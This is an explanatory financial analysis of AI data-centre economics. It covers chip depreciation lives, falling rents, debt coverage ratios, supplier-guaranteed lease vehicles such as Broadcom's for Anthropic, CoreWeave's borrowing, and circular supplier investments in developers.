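The $50bn figure is rounded but plausible. Microsoft (2026) said on its July earnings call that it had added about a gigawatt of capacity in the three months to June, when its capex was $41bn. The comparison is rough, because some of the $41bn went on sites that will open later, and Microsoft also rents buildings that its capex doesn't include. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt cost $50bn to $60bn, of which about $35bn went to Nvidia. Component prices have risen since, so $50bn may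 be low for a site full of the newest chips.

Equipment makes up a smaller share of spending in company accounts than the 80% in the example. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. Part of the gap comes from timing, because a company has to start the building long before it orders the chips. Microsoft's share for short-lived assets, mainly processors and accelerators, rose from half to about three-quarters in a year as it filled its sites. If the example site had Alphabet's split, the six-year charge would be $6.3bn instead of $7.2bn.

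### Why profit lags behind spending

Amazon reported an operating margin of 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, its highest ever, while its free cash flow over the year was deeply negative. Both figures can be right because Amazon will record most of the money it spent in 2026 as an expense on its income statement in later years.

Suppose a company fills one new gigawatt site with $40bn of equipment every January. The table compares what it charges each year under two assumed lives, in billions of dollars:

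| Year | Spent on equipment | Charge with a six-year life | Charge with a three-year life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |

By year six the two charges are equal, because a company that buys the same amount every year eventually charges that amount every year, whatever life it assumes. The assumed life changes the annual charge only during the build-up. If the equipment lasts three years, the company with the six-year estimate overstates its profit by $60bn over the first five years. It also overstates its assets by the same amount, which it eventually has to write off.

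Growing spending delays the catch-up. The companies in the first table are at the equivalent of year one or two and buy more each year, so their current profits are unusually sensitive to the useful life they assume for their assets.

### How long the companies say their servers last

Companies disclose the estimate in their annual reports, usually for servers as a whole and not for accelerators separately. Most of them lengthened it in the years before and during the AI boom:

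| Company | Old life of servers | New life | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years | July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years | 2023 |
| Oracle | 5 years | 6 years | June 2024 |
| Meta | 5 years | 5.5 years | January 2025 |
| Amazon | 6 years | 5 years, for some servers | January 2025 |

In October 2026, Alphabet still said its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. Meta expected that extending the assumed life of its equipment would cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9bn. In the same month that Meta made this change, Amazon shortened the life it assumed for its own equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development.

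In July 2026, Microsoft raised the estimated useful life of its buildings from 15 years to 25. It expected almost no effect on its profit for the year, but the change lowered its capex because fewer leases counted towards it. If a lease runs for the major part of a building's remaining life, which many companies take to mean at least 75%, US rules treat it as a financed purchase and companies include it in capex. A 12-year lease covers 80% of a 15-year life, so it counts as capex, but it covers 48% of a 25-year life, so it normally wouldn't.

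Microsoft lowered its capex forecast twice, but neither reduction is evidence that it wants less compute. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that the company's investment plans for 2026 had not changed and that the shift in leases brought expected capex to about $175bn. In October Microsoft lowered the forecast again, to $170bn, and blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers of capacity. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that capex for the September quarter was $45.2bn, against a forecast of more than $50bn.

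### Burry's accusation and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the largest cloud companies of inflating their earnings. He argued that Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years, so companies should be shortening the chips' assumed useful lives instead of extending them. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

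Burry called the practice a common kind of fraud, but that word doesn't fit because the companies publish their estimates and auditors review them. He was also wrong that all of them had extended the lives, since Amazon had just shortened some. His arithmetic is harder to dismiss, and the growth in spending since then has made it more important. If two-thirds of the four companies' 2026 capex goes on equipment, that is about $490bn. The yearly charge would be $81bn with a six-year life and $162bn with a three-year life. With purchases spread over the year, the gap between the two charges on the 2026 equipment alone would add up to about $200bn by the end of 2028.

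A three-year life would add about $20bn a year to Microsoft's depreciation charge on its 2026 equipment. That would cut its operating income, which was more than $155bn in the fiscal year to June 2026, by roughly an eighth. The effect would grow as Microsoft added equipment bought in 2027. Microsoft would stay very profitable, but a company that earns less from its other businesses and borrows to buy chips would have less profit to absorb the extra charge.

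Nvidia answered in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate accelerators over four to six years because the machines last that long, and that the A100, launched in 2020, was still in heavy use. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, had told investors much the same a few days earlier, and credited better software for keeping the old chips busy. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully occupied. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, said that a batch of H100 chips, the generation after the A100, had come off one contract and gone to a new customer at 95% of the old price.

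All of these people sell chips or rent them out, while Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more candid than most, telling Dwarkesh Patel that month that he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips.

### A chip that works and a chip that earns

Burry replied to Nvidia that a chip can be in use without being profitable. The two sides were partly talking about different things, and three dates can mark the end of a chip's life.

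A working chip covers its running costs until its rent falls below the cost of its electricity and upkeep. That can take a long time, because those running costs don't include the purchase price, which the owner has already paid. But if power is scarce, the owner may switch the chip off sooner. Suppose the old equipment in the example site brings in $3bn a year after running costs. If new chips using the same gigawatt would bring in $5bn a year after running costs and the cost of buying them, the owner makes more money by replacing the old equipment, even though it still works.

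None of these dates tells an accountant how fast the chip loses value on the way. Suppose each year's new chips do 30% more work per dollar than the last. Customers will then pay about 23% less each year for the same old chip, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77. The 30% is an assumption, though not an extravagant one. Microsoft says its own Maia 200 chip performs 30% better per dollar than the latest hardware it already had. If the old chip stays rented for six full years at these falling prices, the rent it has yet to earn shrinks as follows:

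| End of year | Value in the accounts, six-year life | Value in the accounts, four-year life | Share of the six years' rent still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 75% | 71% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 33% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 17% | 0% | 8% |

So even if Nvidia is right that chips earn money for six years, straight-line depreciation over six years could still overstate their value. After three years, the example site's accounts would show equipment worth $20bn, but only about 31% of its rent would still be to come, equivalent to $12.5bn of the equipment's original cost. For the first three years, straight-line depreciation over four years follows the chips' earning power more closely than depreciation over six.

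For a single figure, a reader could therefore spread the cost of the example site's chips over four years, which comes to $10.5bn a year including the building. The choice depends mostly on how fast rents fall. Three years suits someone who expects rents to collapse, and six suits someone who expects shortages to keep old chips expensive.

### Do rents for old chips really fall?

Rental prices for AI chips fell quickly before the shortage of 2026. In June 2025 AWS cut the list price of its H100 servers by 44%, about two years after it first offered them. That works out to 25% a year, close to the assumption in the table. List prices overstate what large customers pay, but a cut of that size suggests that supply had caught up with demand.

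Prices then rose. In January 2026 AWS raised the price of short reservations on servers with eight H200 chips, a newer Nvidia model, from $36.06 to $41.61 an hour, or from about $4.50 to $5.20 per chip. In July Hood told analysts that demand exceeded supply and that the shortage was visible in spot prices, the prices for immediate use. Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute throughout the third quarter. At the end of October Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said his company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking them almost as fast.

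Rising component costs helped too, because when new servers cost more, customers will pay more for old ones that do the same work. Software can also raise the value of old chips. Microsoft says it has quadrupled the amount of work its systems do for Copilot, its AI assistant, since the start of 2026, partly through better software. But rivals improve their software too, and if the price of an AI answer falls as fast as the number of answers per chip rises, the chip earns no more than before.

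This is good evidence that six-year lives were reasonable in 2026 for chips bought around 2021, but weaker evidence about the chips companies are buying now. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capex at just over $2 trillion, of which they spent more than $515bn in the first nine months of 2026. The old chips cited as evidence come from a much smaller fleet, and companies can easily find uses for a small number of old machines during a shortage. In 2030 the chips bought in 2026 will all be four years old, and companies will need to find customers for far more old chips than they do now.

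Buyers will also have more suppliers to choose from. Amazon intends to offer its Trainium chips outside its own data centres from the end of 2027, and Alphabet is already selling TPU systems. This competition should push rents down if demand doesn't grow as fast as supply.

The market may already have turned. In early December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates, after OpenAI's run rate had stayed at about $50bn from September to November. Unsold new servers mainly hurt Nvidia and its resellers, but lower rents reduce the value of every chip already installed. This is only one report, and rents could recover within months, since AWS cut prices in June 2025 and raised some in January 2026. But it weakens the argument that a shortage will protect owners for the whole of a chip's six-year life, because the shortage may have lasted less than a year.

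### Breakdowns, early retirement and resale

Physical failure probably doesn't limit the life of these chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days and traced 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If all 220 of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed each year, and about three in ten within four years. The real rate is lower, because engineers can clear many such faults by restarting or repairing the machine. Training also works chips harder than most other uses do.

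Early retirement of equipment is better evidence for Burry. Amazon took a charge of about $920m in the last quarter of 2024 for servers and networking equipment that it retired early. The charge was small next to the company's equipment purchases, and some of it may have been for ordinary servers. But Amazon had estimated a six-year life for its machines and was retiring some of them sooner, while AI demand was growing quickly.

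Resale prices would largely settle how fast chips lose value, since the price of a used chip is roughly what a buyer expects it to earn over the rest of its life. But large owners rarely sell accelerators in bulk, and the prices of a few chips sold online are weak evidence of the value of 100,000. A forced sale by a bankrupt cloud company would be a harsher test of chip values than any so far.

Hood responded to fears of overbuilding by saying that most of Microsoft's spending goes on processors and accelerators, which it can order late, so it can slow down if demand weakens. That helps Microsoft avoid overspending in future, but it doesn't help with chips that are already running. Nadella added that people in the industry were all reading a book about 1873, when a railway boom in the United States ended in a financial panic. Chips wear out much sooner than the railways' track, which was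 still useful decades later.

### Who bears the loss

A signed contract protects a cloud company from falling chip rents until the contract ends. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft buys short-lived equipment to match the length of its customers' contracts. If a customer has promised to pay for five of a chip's six years, the owner risks lower rent only in the last year. Until then, falling rents hurt the customer, who keeps paying the old price while rivals rent newer chips for less.

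It is unclear how much of the chips' useful lives contracts cover. Microsoft's contracted backlog had an average length of 2.3 years in June 2026, but that includes office software and other business products. If its accelerator contracts were that short, Microsoft would have to find new customers at market prices for more than half of a six-year chip life. Anthropic's five-year leases from Broadcom leave the chips' owner with much less risk. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is easy to end, so SpaceX bears nearly all of the risk.

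A contract also protects the owner only while the customer keeps paying. If a developer stops paying after three years, the owner has to rent out three-year-old chips at the market price. At the example site, that would be about $5.5bn a year if rents had fallen by 23% annually, compared with $12bn under the contract. The owner would still cover its running costs, but would have far less left to pay its lenders.

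## How to test whether the debt can be served

The coverage ratio tests whether a data-centre owner can pay its lenders. It is the cash available in a period divided by the debt service, which is the interest and principal due in that period. If the ratio is below 1, the owner has to find the rest of the money elsewhere. Profit alone doesn't show whether the owner can pay, because depreciation lowers profit but uses no cash, and repayments of principal don't count as a cost.

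### Coverage on the example site

Suppose the owner of the one-gigawatt example site, which cost $50bn, borrowed $40bn of that at 8% and repays it in five equal yearly payments. For a loan at interest rate r over n years, the yearly payment is

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With these numbers, the yearly payment is $10.0bn. Interest makes up $3.2bn of that in the first year and $0.7bn in the fifth. The site brings in $12bn of rent and spends $1bn on electricity and staff, which leaves $11bn available to pay the lenders. Repaying the same loan over seven years, also shown in the table, would lower the yearly payment to $7.7bn.

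| Fall in rent | Cash after running costs, $bn | Coverage, five-year loan | Coverage, seven-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

With the five-year loan, an 8% fall in rent brings coverage down to 1. A 20% fall leaves the owner $1.4bn short every year, and a 40% fall leaves it $3.8bn short.

The interest rate matters less than the length of the loan. Cutting the rate from 8% to 5.75% would lower the five-year payment to $9.4bn and raise coverage at full rent to 1.17, whereas extending the loan to seven years at 8% would raise coverage to 1.43. Most of each payment on a short loan is principal, so a lower rate reduces the payment only slightly.

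### When the loan outlasts the chips

The seven-year loan looks safer only while the tenant is paying $12bn a year. Suppose the tenant leaves after five years, when the owner still owes $13.7bn, and the owner rents out the old chips at the market price. If rents for the same chips fall by 23% a year, the site earns $3.2bn in year six and $2.5bn in year seven. After running costs, that leaves $2.2bn and $1.5bn to meet payments of $7.7bn a year, so coverage in year six is 0.29.

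The owner could have prepared for this by saving its early surplus. In each of the first five years it had $3.3bn left after paying its lenders, or $16.6bn in total, which is more than the last two payments combined. If it kept the money, the lenders are safe. If it paid the money out to shareholders or spent it on another site, the lenders have to rely on the building, which cost $10bn, and on old chips. Lenders often insist on a reserve account or early repayment for this reason. When a loan runs longer than the tenant's contract, a reader should find out where the early surplus goes.

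Many bonds require only interest payments until the end date, when the borrower repays the whole principal, usually by borrowing again. On those terms the example site would owe $3.2bn a year until the last year, when it would owe $43.2bn. Before then, its coverage would be 3.4 at full rent and 1.9 after a 40% fall in rent. Some companies publish a ratio based on interest alone, which can look excellent until the year the principal is due.

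### Who has borrowed

The largest cloud companies borrow in their own names, and lenders can seek repayment from the whole business. Special-purpose vehicles and landlords borrow against one site or one set of chips. The table gives examples from each group.

| Borrower | Debt | Interest rate | Due | What the lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $30bn of bonds sold in October 2025 | 4.2% to 5.75% | 2030 to 2065 | Meta's whole business |
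| Vehicle for Meta's Louisiana site | $27.3bn | about 6.6% | 2049 | Meta's rent and a capped guarantee |
| Vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic | $34.5bn | 5.75% on the largest part | over five years | Anthropic's rent, the chips and Broadcom |
| Lake Mariner data centre, New York | $3.2bn | 7.75% | 2030 | Rent from the cloud company Fluidstack, with support from Google |
| CoreWeave | $2bn of unsecured notes sold in May 2025 | 9.25% | 2030 | CoreWeave's business, after its secured lenders |

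Meta and CoreWeave both sold five-year debt in 2025, and CoreWeave pays more than twice the rate.

Amazon arranged a $17.5bn loan that it can draw on later, according to Filings Digest's *The Buildout Goes Off-Balance-Sheet* (2026). 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* reports that Amazon also sold about C$14bn of bonds, the largest issue ever in Canadian dollars, and that Alphabet planned to raise $85bn by selling shares. Selling shares adds no debt service, so it would not reduce Alphabet's coverage.

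Oracle is a more stretched borrower. By the end of 2025 it had more than $100bn of debt and $248bn of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and lasting 15 to 19 years. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45bn to $50bn during the year, about half of it from shares and similar instruments. Its largest AI customer is OpenAI, whose contract is reportedly worth $300bn. Income from Oracle's big software business could also help service the debt, but that business is much smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

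A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns a group of assets and carries the debt that paid for them. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the vehicle for Meta's Louisiana site, and Meta owns the rest. The vehicle's bonds run until 2049, but Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with the option to extend. To reassure lenders, Meta promised a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost value. The vehicle pays roughly one percentage point more interest than Meta paid on its own 20-year bonds the same month. On $27.3bn of debt, that is about $300m a year to keep the debt out of Meta's accounts.

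### The vehicle that bought Anthropic's chips

On 9 June 2026, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced a $35bn financing with Blackstone, another investment firm, and the chip designer Broadcom. The money buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helped to design, for Anthropic to use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a company set up for the deal borrows from investors, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans, and the lenders can take the racks if Anthropic stops paying.

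The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never much exceeds the value of the chips they could seize. The loans come in three parts, or tranches. Banks bought $6bn of A1 notes, which pay one percentage point more than US government bonds. Insurers and other institutions bought $24bn of A2 notes at 5.75%. The last $4.5bn, the B notes, pays 8.5% because the vehicle repays it only after A1 and A2. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, put in another $0.8bn as the vehicle's owner, according to 张.

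The owner's money is therefore only about 2% of the total, so a small fall in the value of the chips would wipe it out. That would alarm an ordinary lender, but the A1 and A2 lenders accepted it because Broadcom has promised to cover their losses.

If the vehicle draws all the debt, repays it evenly over five years and pays about 5% on the A1 notes, debt service would be about $8.2bn a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81bn in October, so it could easily pay this one bill. But it has also committed to $70.7bn of compute and infrastructure payments in the year to September 2027, and it has other suppliers to pay.

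The arrangement keeps the vehicle's debt out of Anthropic's accounts, but Anthropic still records a lease liability once the racks are in use. Adding the vehicle's $34.5bn to Anthropic's lease liabilities would count much of the same money twice.

### If Anthropic stops paying

Broadcom's quarterly report to the SEC describes the guarantee without naming Anthropic. Broadcom says it will back "the customer's lease obligations" over five years, up to $29bn. Its exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as the customer pays. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease and either use the racks or find another tenant, or it can have the racks sold.

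Suppose all the racks were in place from the start and Anthropic stopped paying after two years. The vehicle would still owe about $19.0bn on the A1 and A2 notes and $2.9bn on the B notes. What each party loses depends on the price the racks fetch:

| Sale price of the racks, $bn | A1 and A2 lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays them | B lenders get | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 19.0 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
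| 20 | 19.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 17 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |

A price of $17bn is 48% of what the racks cost. A chip that works for six years would have the same share of its earning power left after two years if rents fell by 23% a year. So the B lenders could lose everything in a fairly ordinary market, while Broadcom paid only $2bn. If Anthropic defaulted, it would probably be in a bad market, with many other chips for sale, and the price could be much lower.

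Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, points out that the $29bn is a gross figure. US rules require a guarantor to state the most it could pay, without subtracting anything it might recover from the assets. No filing gives the resale value of the racks, so an outsider can't work out the likely cost. The cap is $1bn below the combined A1 and A2 notes, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of the early debt before the vehicle draws the last of it.

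The gap in interest rates gives a rough estimate of the guarantee's value. A2 lenders accepted a rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders did, a difference of $660m a year on $24bn. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit, because A2 lenders are also paid before B lenders and would have accepted a somewhat lower rate for that reason alone.

The Financial Times reported, as 张 recounts, that some bidders could not get Anthropic's financial data before it filed for its listing. They could read Broadcom's accounts, which mattered more for the A1 and A2 notes.

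### Can the guarantor pay?

Broadcom had $65bn of debt and $19.6bn of cash in early May 2026. The rating agency S&P called the guarantee slightly negative for Broadcom's credit, which seems about right. Broadcom's operations generated $10.5bn of cash in the quarter to 3 May. At that rate, they would generate the full $29bn in less than nine months.

A company of this size can manage one such guarantee, but Broadcom has already agreed to another. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone arranged $63bn to buy more Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (Reuters, published by KSL) puts the senior debt at about $43.5bn. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes Broadcom's support for the senior lenders as a promise to absorb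 losses if Anthropic defaults. Nobody has published a cap on those losses. If the promise covers all the senior debt, Broadcom's maximum exposure would rise to about $72bn, or roughly 21 months of operating cash at the spring rate.

The credit-rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say they want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The first deal needed a $29bn guarantee for a little over one gigawatt. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would need guarantees of more than $500bn, less whatever the tenants had repaid by then. Broadcom can't credibly promise that much, so later deals will need other guarantors, or lenders who trust the AI developers to repay.

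Broadcom's risks also tend to occur together. Anthropic is expected to become its largest compute customer in 2027, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, also from Reuters. Part of the cash flow that makes the guarantee look affordable comes from Anthropic, so if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose that income just as it had to pay Anthropic's lenders.

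Broadcom presents the guarantees as a way to win orders. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, told analysts that the company was helping two leading AI developers "bridge the gap" between their cash flow and their upfront investment, according to SiliconANGLE. That description is reasonable, but as guarantor Broadcom takes on the risk that the developers' cash flow never catches up with their investment.

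### The landlords behind the chips

Other companies also borrowed to build the data centres that house the chips. Epoch AI counts about $15.2bn of debt across five sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. At each site a project company borrows and builds, Fluidstack rents the finished space, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

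Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease at Lake Mariner, which the developer TeraWulf is building. The $3.2bn of notes comes due in 2030, about halfway through the lease. TeraWulf will presumably have to borrow again to repay what is left, at whatever rate lenders then charge. That should be easy if Fluidstack is still paying rent and Google still backs the payments. It would be much harder if lenders had lost interest in AI that year, even if Fluidstack had never paid late.

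Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, since investors committed nearly $50bn to a programme that Anthropic announced when its run-rate revenue was below $9bn. But suppliers backed $45.2bn (91%) of that. Lenders took on Anthropic's credit risk without supplier backing for only $4.5bn, and charged 8.5% interest. The deals are better evidence that investors will lend to suppliers such as Broadcom and Google than that they will lend to AI developers.

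### A cloud giant and a neocloud

If rent at the example site fell by 40%, its owner would be $3.8bn a year short. If the owner were Microsoft, it could cover the shortfall with about 2.5% of its operating income, which was more than $155bn in its fiscal year to June 2026. The site would be a bad investment, but its lenders would still be paid.

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that borrows to buy accelerators and rents them out. It expects revenue of $13bn to $13.3bn in 2026, so the same shortfall would take 29% of its revenue. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), it had revenue of $3.66bn in the third quarter and paid $846m of net interest, or 23% of revenue. Without the interest it would have made about $137m before tax, so its customers pay enough to cover the running costs and the wear on the chips, but very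 little of the interest.

CoreWeave's revenue has so far kept pace with its debt. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026) reports net interest of $640m in the second quarter, about 25% of its $2.58bn revenue. The company pays interest on new sites before they open, so that share should fall if it stops growing. But it plans capex of $37bn to $39bn in 2026, almost three times its annual revenue.

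CoreWeave had about $132.5bn of contracted backlog at the end of September, but it will collect that money only if its customers can pay. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. CoreWeave has since signed very large contracts with OpenAI and Meta. These spread the risk, but CoreWeave now relies less on Microsoft's credit and more on that of OpenAI, which expects to burn $45bn in 2026.

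Customers have also begun to act as lenders. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, reports that CoreWeave's free cash flow for the quarter was about minus $7.5bn and that it expects $9bn of prepayments. Customer advances normally count as operating cash flow. If CoreWeave followed that rule, its operations would have used cash without the $2.1bn of advances. CoreWeave pays no interest or monthly instalments on an advance, but it has to repay it in computing, so those machines will bring in less cash later. Including advances in a coverage ratio therefore raises the ratio this year and lowers it when CoreWeave provides the computing.

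Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that CoreWeave said in November it would not sell new unsecured debt for now. Unsecured lenders have no chips or contracts to seize, and they are paid after the lenders who do. On the day CoreWeave raised its forecast, one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business". Both can be true, because a company can sell everything it offers and still owe too much.

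### How much of the spending depends on debt

Global Data Center Hub says that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash, while neoclouds have to use outside money. This is still mostly true of the four companies, but all except Microsoft have begun to spend more on capex than their operations bring in. If lenders disappeared, the four companies could cut spending on new sites and still be very profitable.

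In its Financial Stability Report of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of that to come from outside financing, mostly debt. It was concerned that a fall in AI companies' share prices could lead to losses on loans, because the companies were borrowing more and depended on one another.

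The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimated in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) that private credit to AI companies exceeded $200bn and could reach $300bn to $600bn by 2030. Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks. The paper also found that lenders charged AI companies about the same as other borrowers, although share prices assumed extraordinary growth. Either the lenders were ignoring a lot of risk or shareholders were too hopeful.

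The amounts have grown quickly since. The two vehicles buying chips for Anthropic together account for $98bn, although banks are lending part of it. According to 张, Morgan Stanley expected in June 2026 that US AI financing in the capital markets would reach $400bn and perhaps pass $1 trillion by 2028, compared with capex of about $1.8 trillion over two years. Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging such deals, including both Anthropic deals, so its forecast may be too high.

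The richest companies do most of the spending, and they still fund most of it with cash they have earned. The debt is concentrated among companies with much less cash, many of which depend on the same few tenants. An average for the whole industry therefore hides the borrowers most likely to fail.

### How a developer's shortfall would reach lenders

A developer that ran short of cash would probably ask its suppliers for lower rent long before it stopped paying. A neocloud or a vehicle would find it hardest to agree, since a 20% discount would cut the example site's coverage from 1.10 to 0.86. Its lenders would have to approve the discount and bear its cost. They may prefer that to seizing the chips, but reaching an agreement with dozens of lenders takes longer than the developer can wait.

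Anthropic's contract with Broadcom could make a shortfall worse. Anthropic can issue notes instead of paying rent in cash, but Rijo found that the interest rate on them rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. KSL reports that certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payable at once and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes, so it could lose some of this credit when it needs it.

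If the developer stopped paying, the owner would take the first losses, followed by the B lenders. Guarantors would pay next, as long as they were solvent. The racks would go on sale, and a large sale would lower the price of everyone else's chips. Owners whose contracts were about to end would have to accept lower rents, and some of their loans would then fall below a coverage ratio of 1 as well. A default by one tenant could therefore hurt lenders who had never dealt with it.

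Some of the losses could reach people who have never heard of these vehicles. Apollo arranged the first Anthropic deal and owns the vehicle. Its insurance company, Athene, which sells retirement products, bought A2 notes, part of the vehicle's safest debt. Athene's capital and Broadcom's guarantee help protect its customers, so this deal alone doesn't put them in much danger. But if insurers buy many similar notes that all rely on a handful of AI developers and chip companies, their holdings will be less diversified than they appear.

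The trouble so far has been minor, and none of the following events cost a lender any money. CoreWeave disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that it had broken the terms of a $7.6bn loan the year before. It had missed no payments, and the lenders waived the breaches. Around the end of 2025, lenders also relaxed some conditions on a later CoreWeave loan while a data-centre developer was running late. In 2025 S&P and Moody's both rated Oracle two steps above junk with a negative outlook, meaning a downgrade may follow.

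They also happened while demand for computing was rising, and none of them showed how much a lender recovers from seized chips. Most of the large loans are too recent to provide evidence on this. Racks for the first Anthropic vehicle began arriving only in mid-2026, and deliveries for the $63bn vehicle start in 2027. Their lenders will therefore depend on the rent that developers pay between now and the early 2030s.

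## How to account for suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the rent those lenders rely on comes from the suppliers' own money. On 20 November 2026, the day after its shares began trading, Anthropic (2026) announced that seven chip and cloud companies had paid it about $26.0bn for new non-voting shares. Anthropic will spend much of the money it raised on compute, some of it with the same companies. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

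### Ten billion dollars round the loop

Suppose a chip maker pays $10bn for new shares that make up 2% of a developer. The developer spends all of it on the chip maker's chips, which cost $3bn to make and should last four years. A year later, an outside investor buys a few shares at twice the price. In billions of dollars:

| Event | Chip maker's accounts | Developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker buys the shares | cash −10, investments +10 | cash +10, equity +10 |
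| Developer buys the chips | revenue +10, cost of chips −3, cash +10 | cash −10, chips +10 |
| Developer uses the chips for a year | no entry | depreciation −2.5 |
| Outside investor pays double | investments +10, gain +10 | only the new investor's cash |

No end customer has paid anything, but the chip maker reports $10bn of revenue and, including the gain on its shares in the developer, $17bn of profit. Its cash has fallen by the $3bn it spent making the chips. The developer's valuation has risen from $500bn to $1 trillion.

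This is legal because the chip maker did sell chips and does own shares. If it pays more for the shares than they are worth, US accounting rules generally require it to subtract the excess from its revenue as a discount to a customer. But shares in an unlisted developer are hard to value. The seven suppliers paid the same $83 as the public, so the concern about overpaying is weak in their case.

It matters more whether the chip maker could have sold the chips to someone else. If it had buyers for everything it could make, its revenue would have been $10bn anyway, and the investment only changed who got the chips. If it had chips to spare, the shares effectively cost it $3bn, and it could afford to pay more for them than an ordinary investor would. Its revenue would then be weak evidence of demand, and the price it paid weak evidence of the developer's value.

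### OpenAI's suppliers, from announcement to payment

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI would fill data centres with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in Smith's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025). By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). That month OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30bn instead.

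In July the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee $250bn of OpenAI's data-centre rent. The guarantee it signed in August covered $105bn, according to Francis in *Is there an AI bubble?*, a website that tracks these deals. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to, so neither figure belongs in a total of money invested.

In the same February announcement, Amazon agreed to invest $50bn in OpenAI, more than Nvidia did, though $35bn of that depended on conditions. The two suppliers' pledges make up about two-thirds of the $122bn round.

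In AMD's deal with OpenAI, the supplier gives shares to its customer instead of buying shares in it. In October 2025 AMD issued OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches targets of up to $600. At $600, all the shares would be worth $96bn. The companies scheduled the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026. Because the warrants go to a customer, AMD has to treat their value as a discount and deduct it from revenue, which makes this deal easier to follow in the accounts than Nvidia's.

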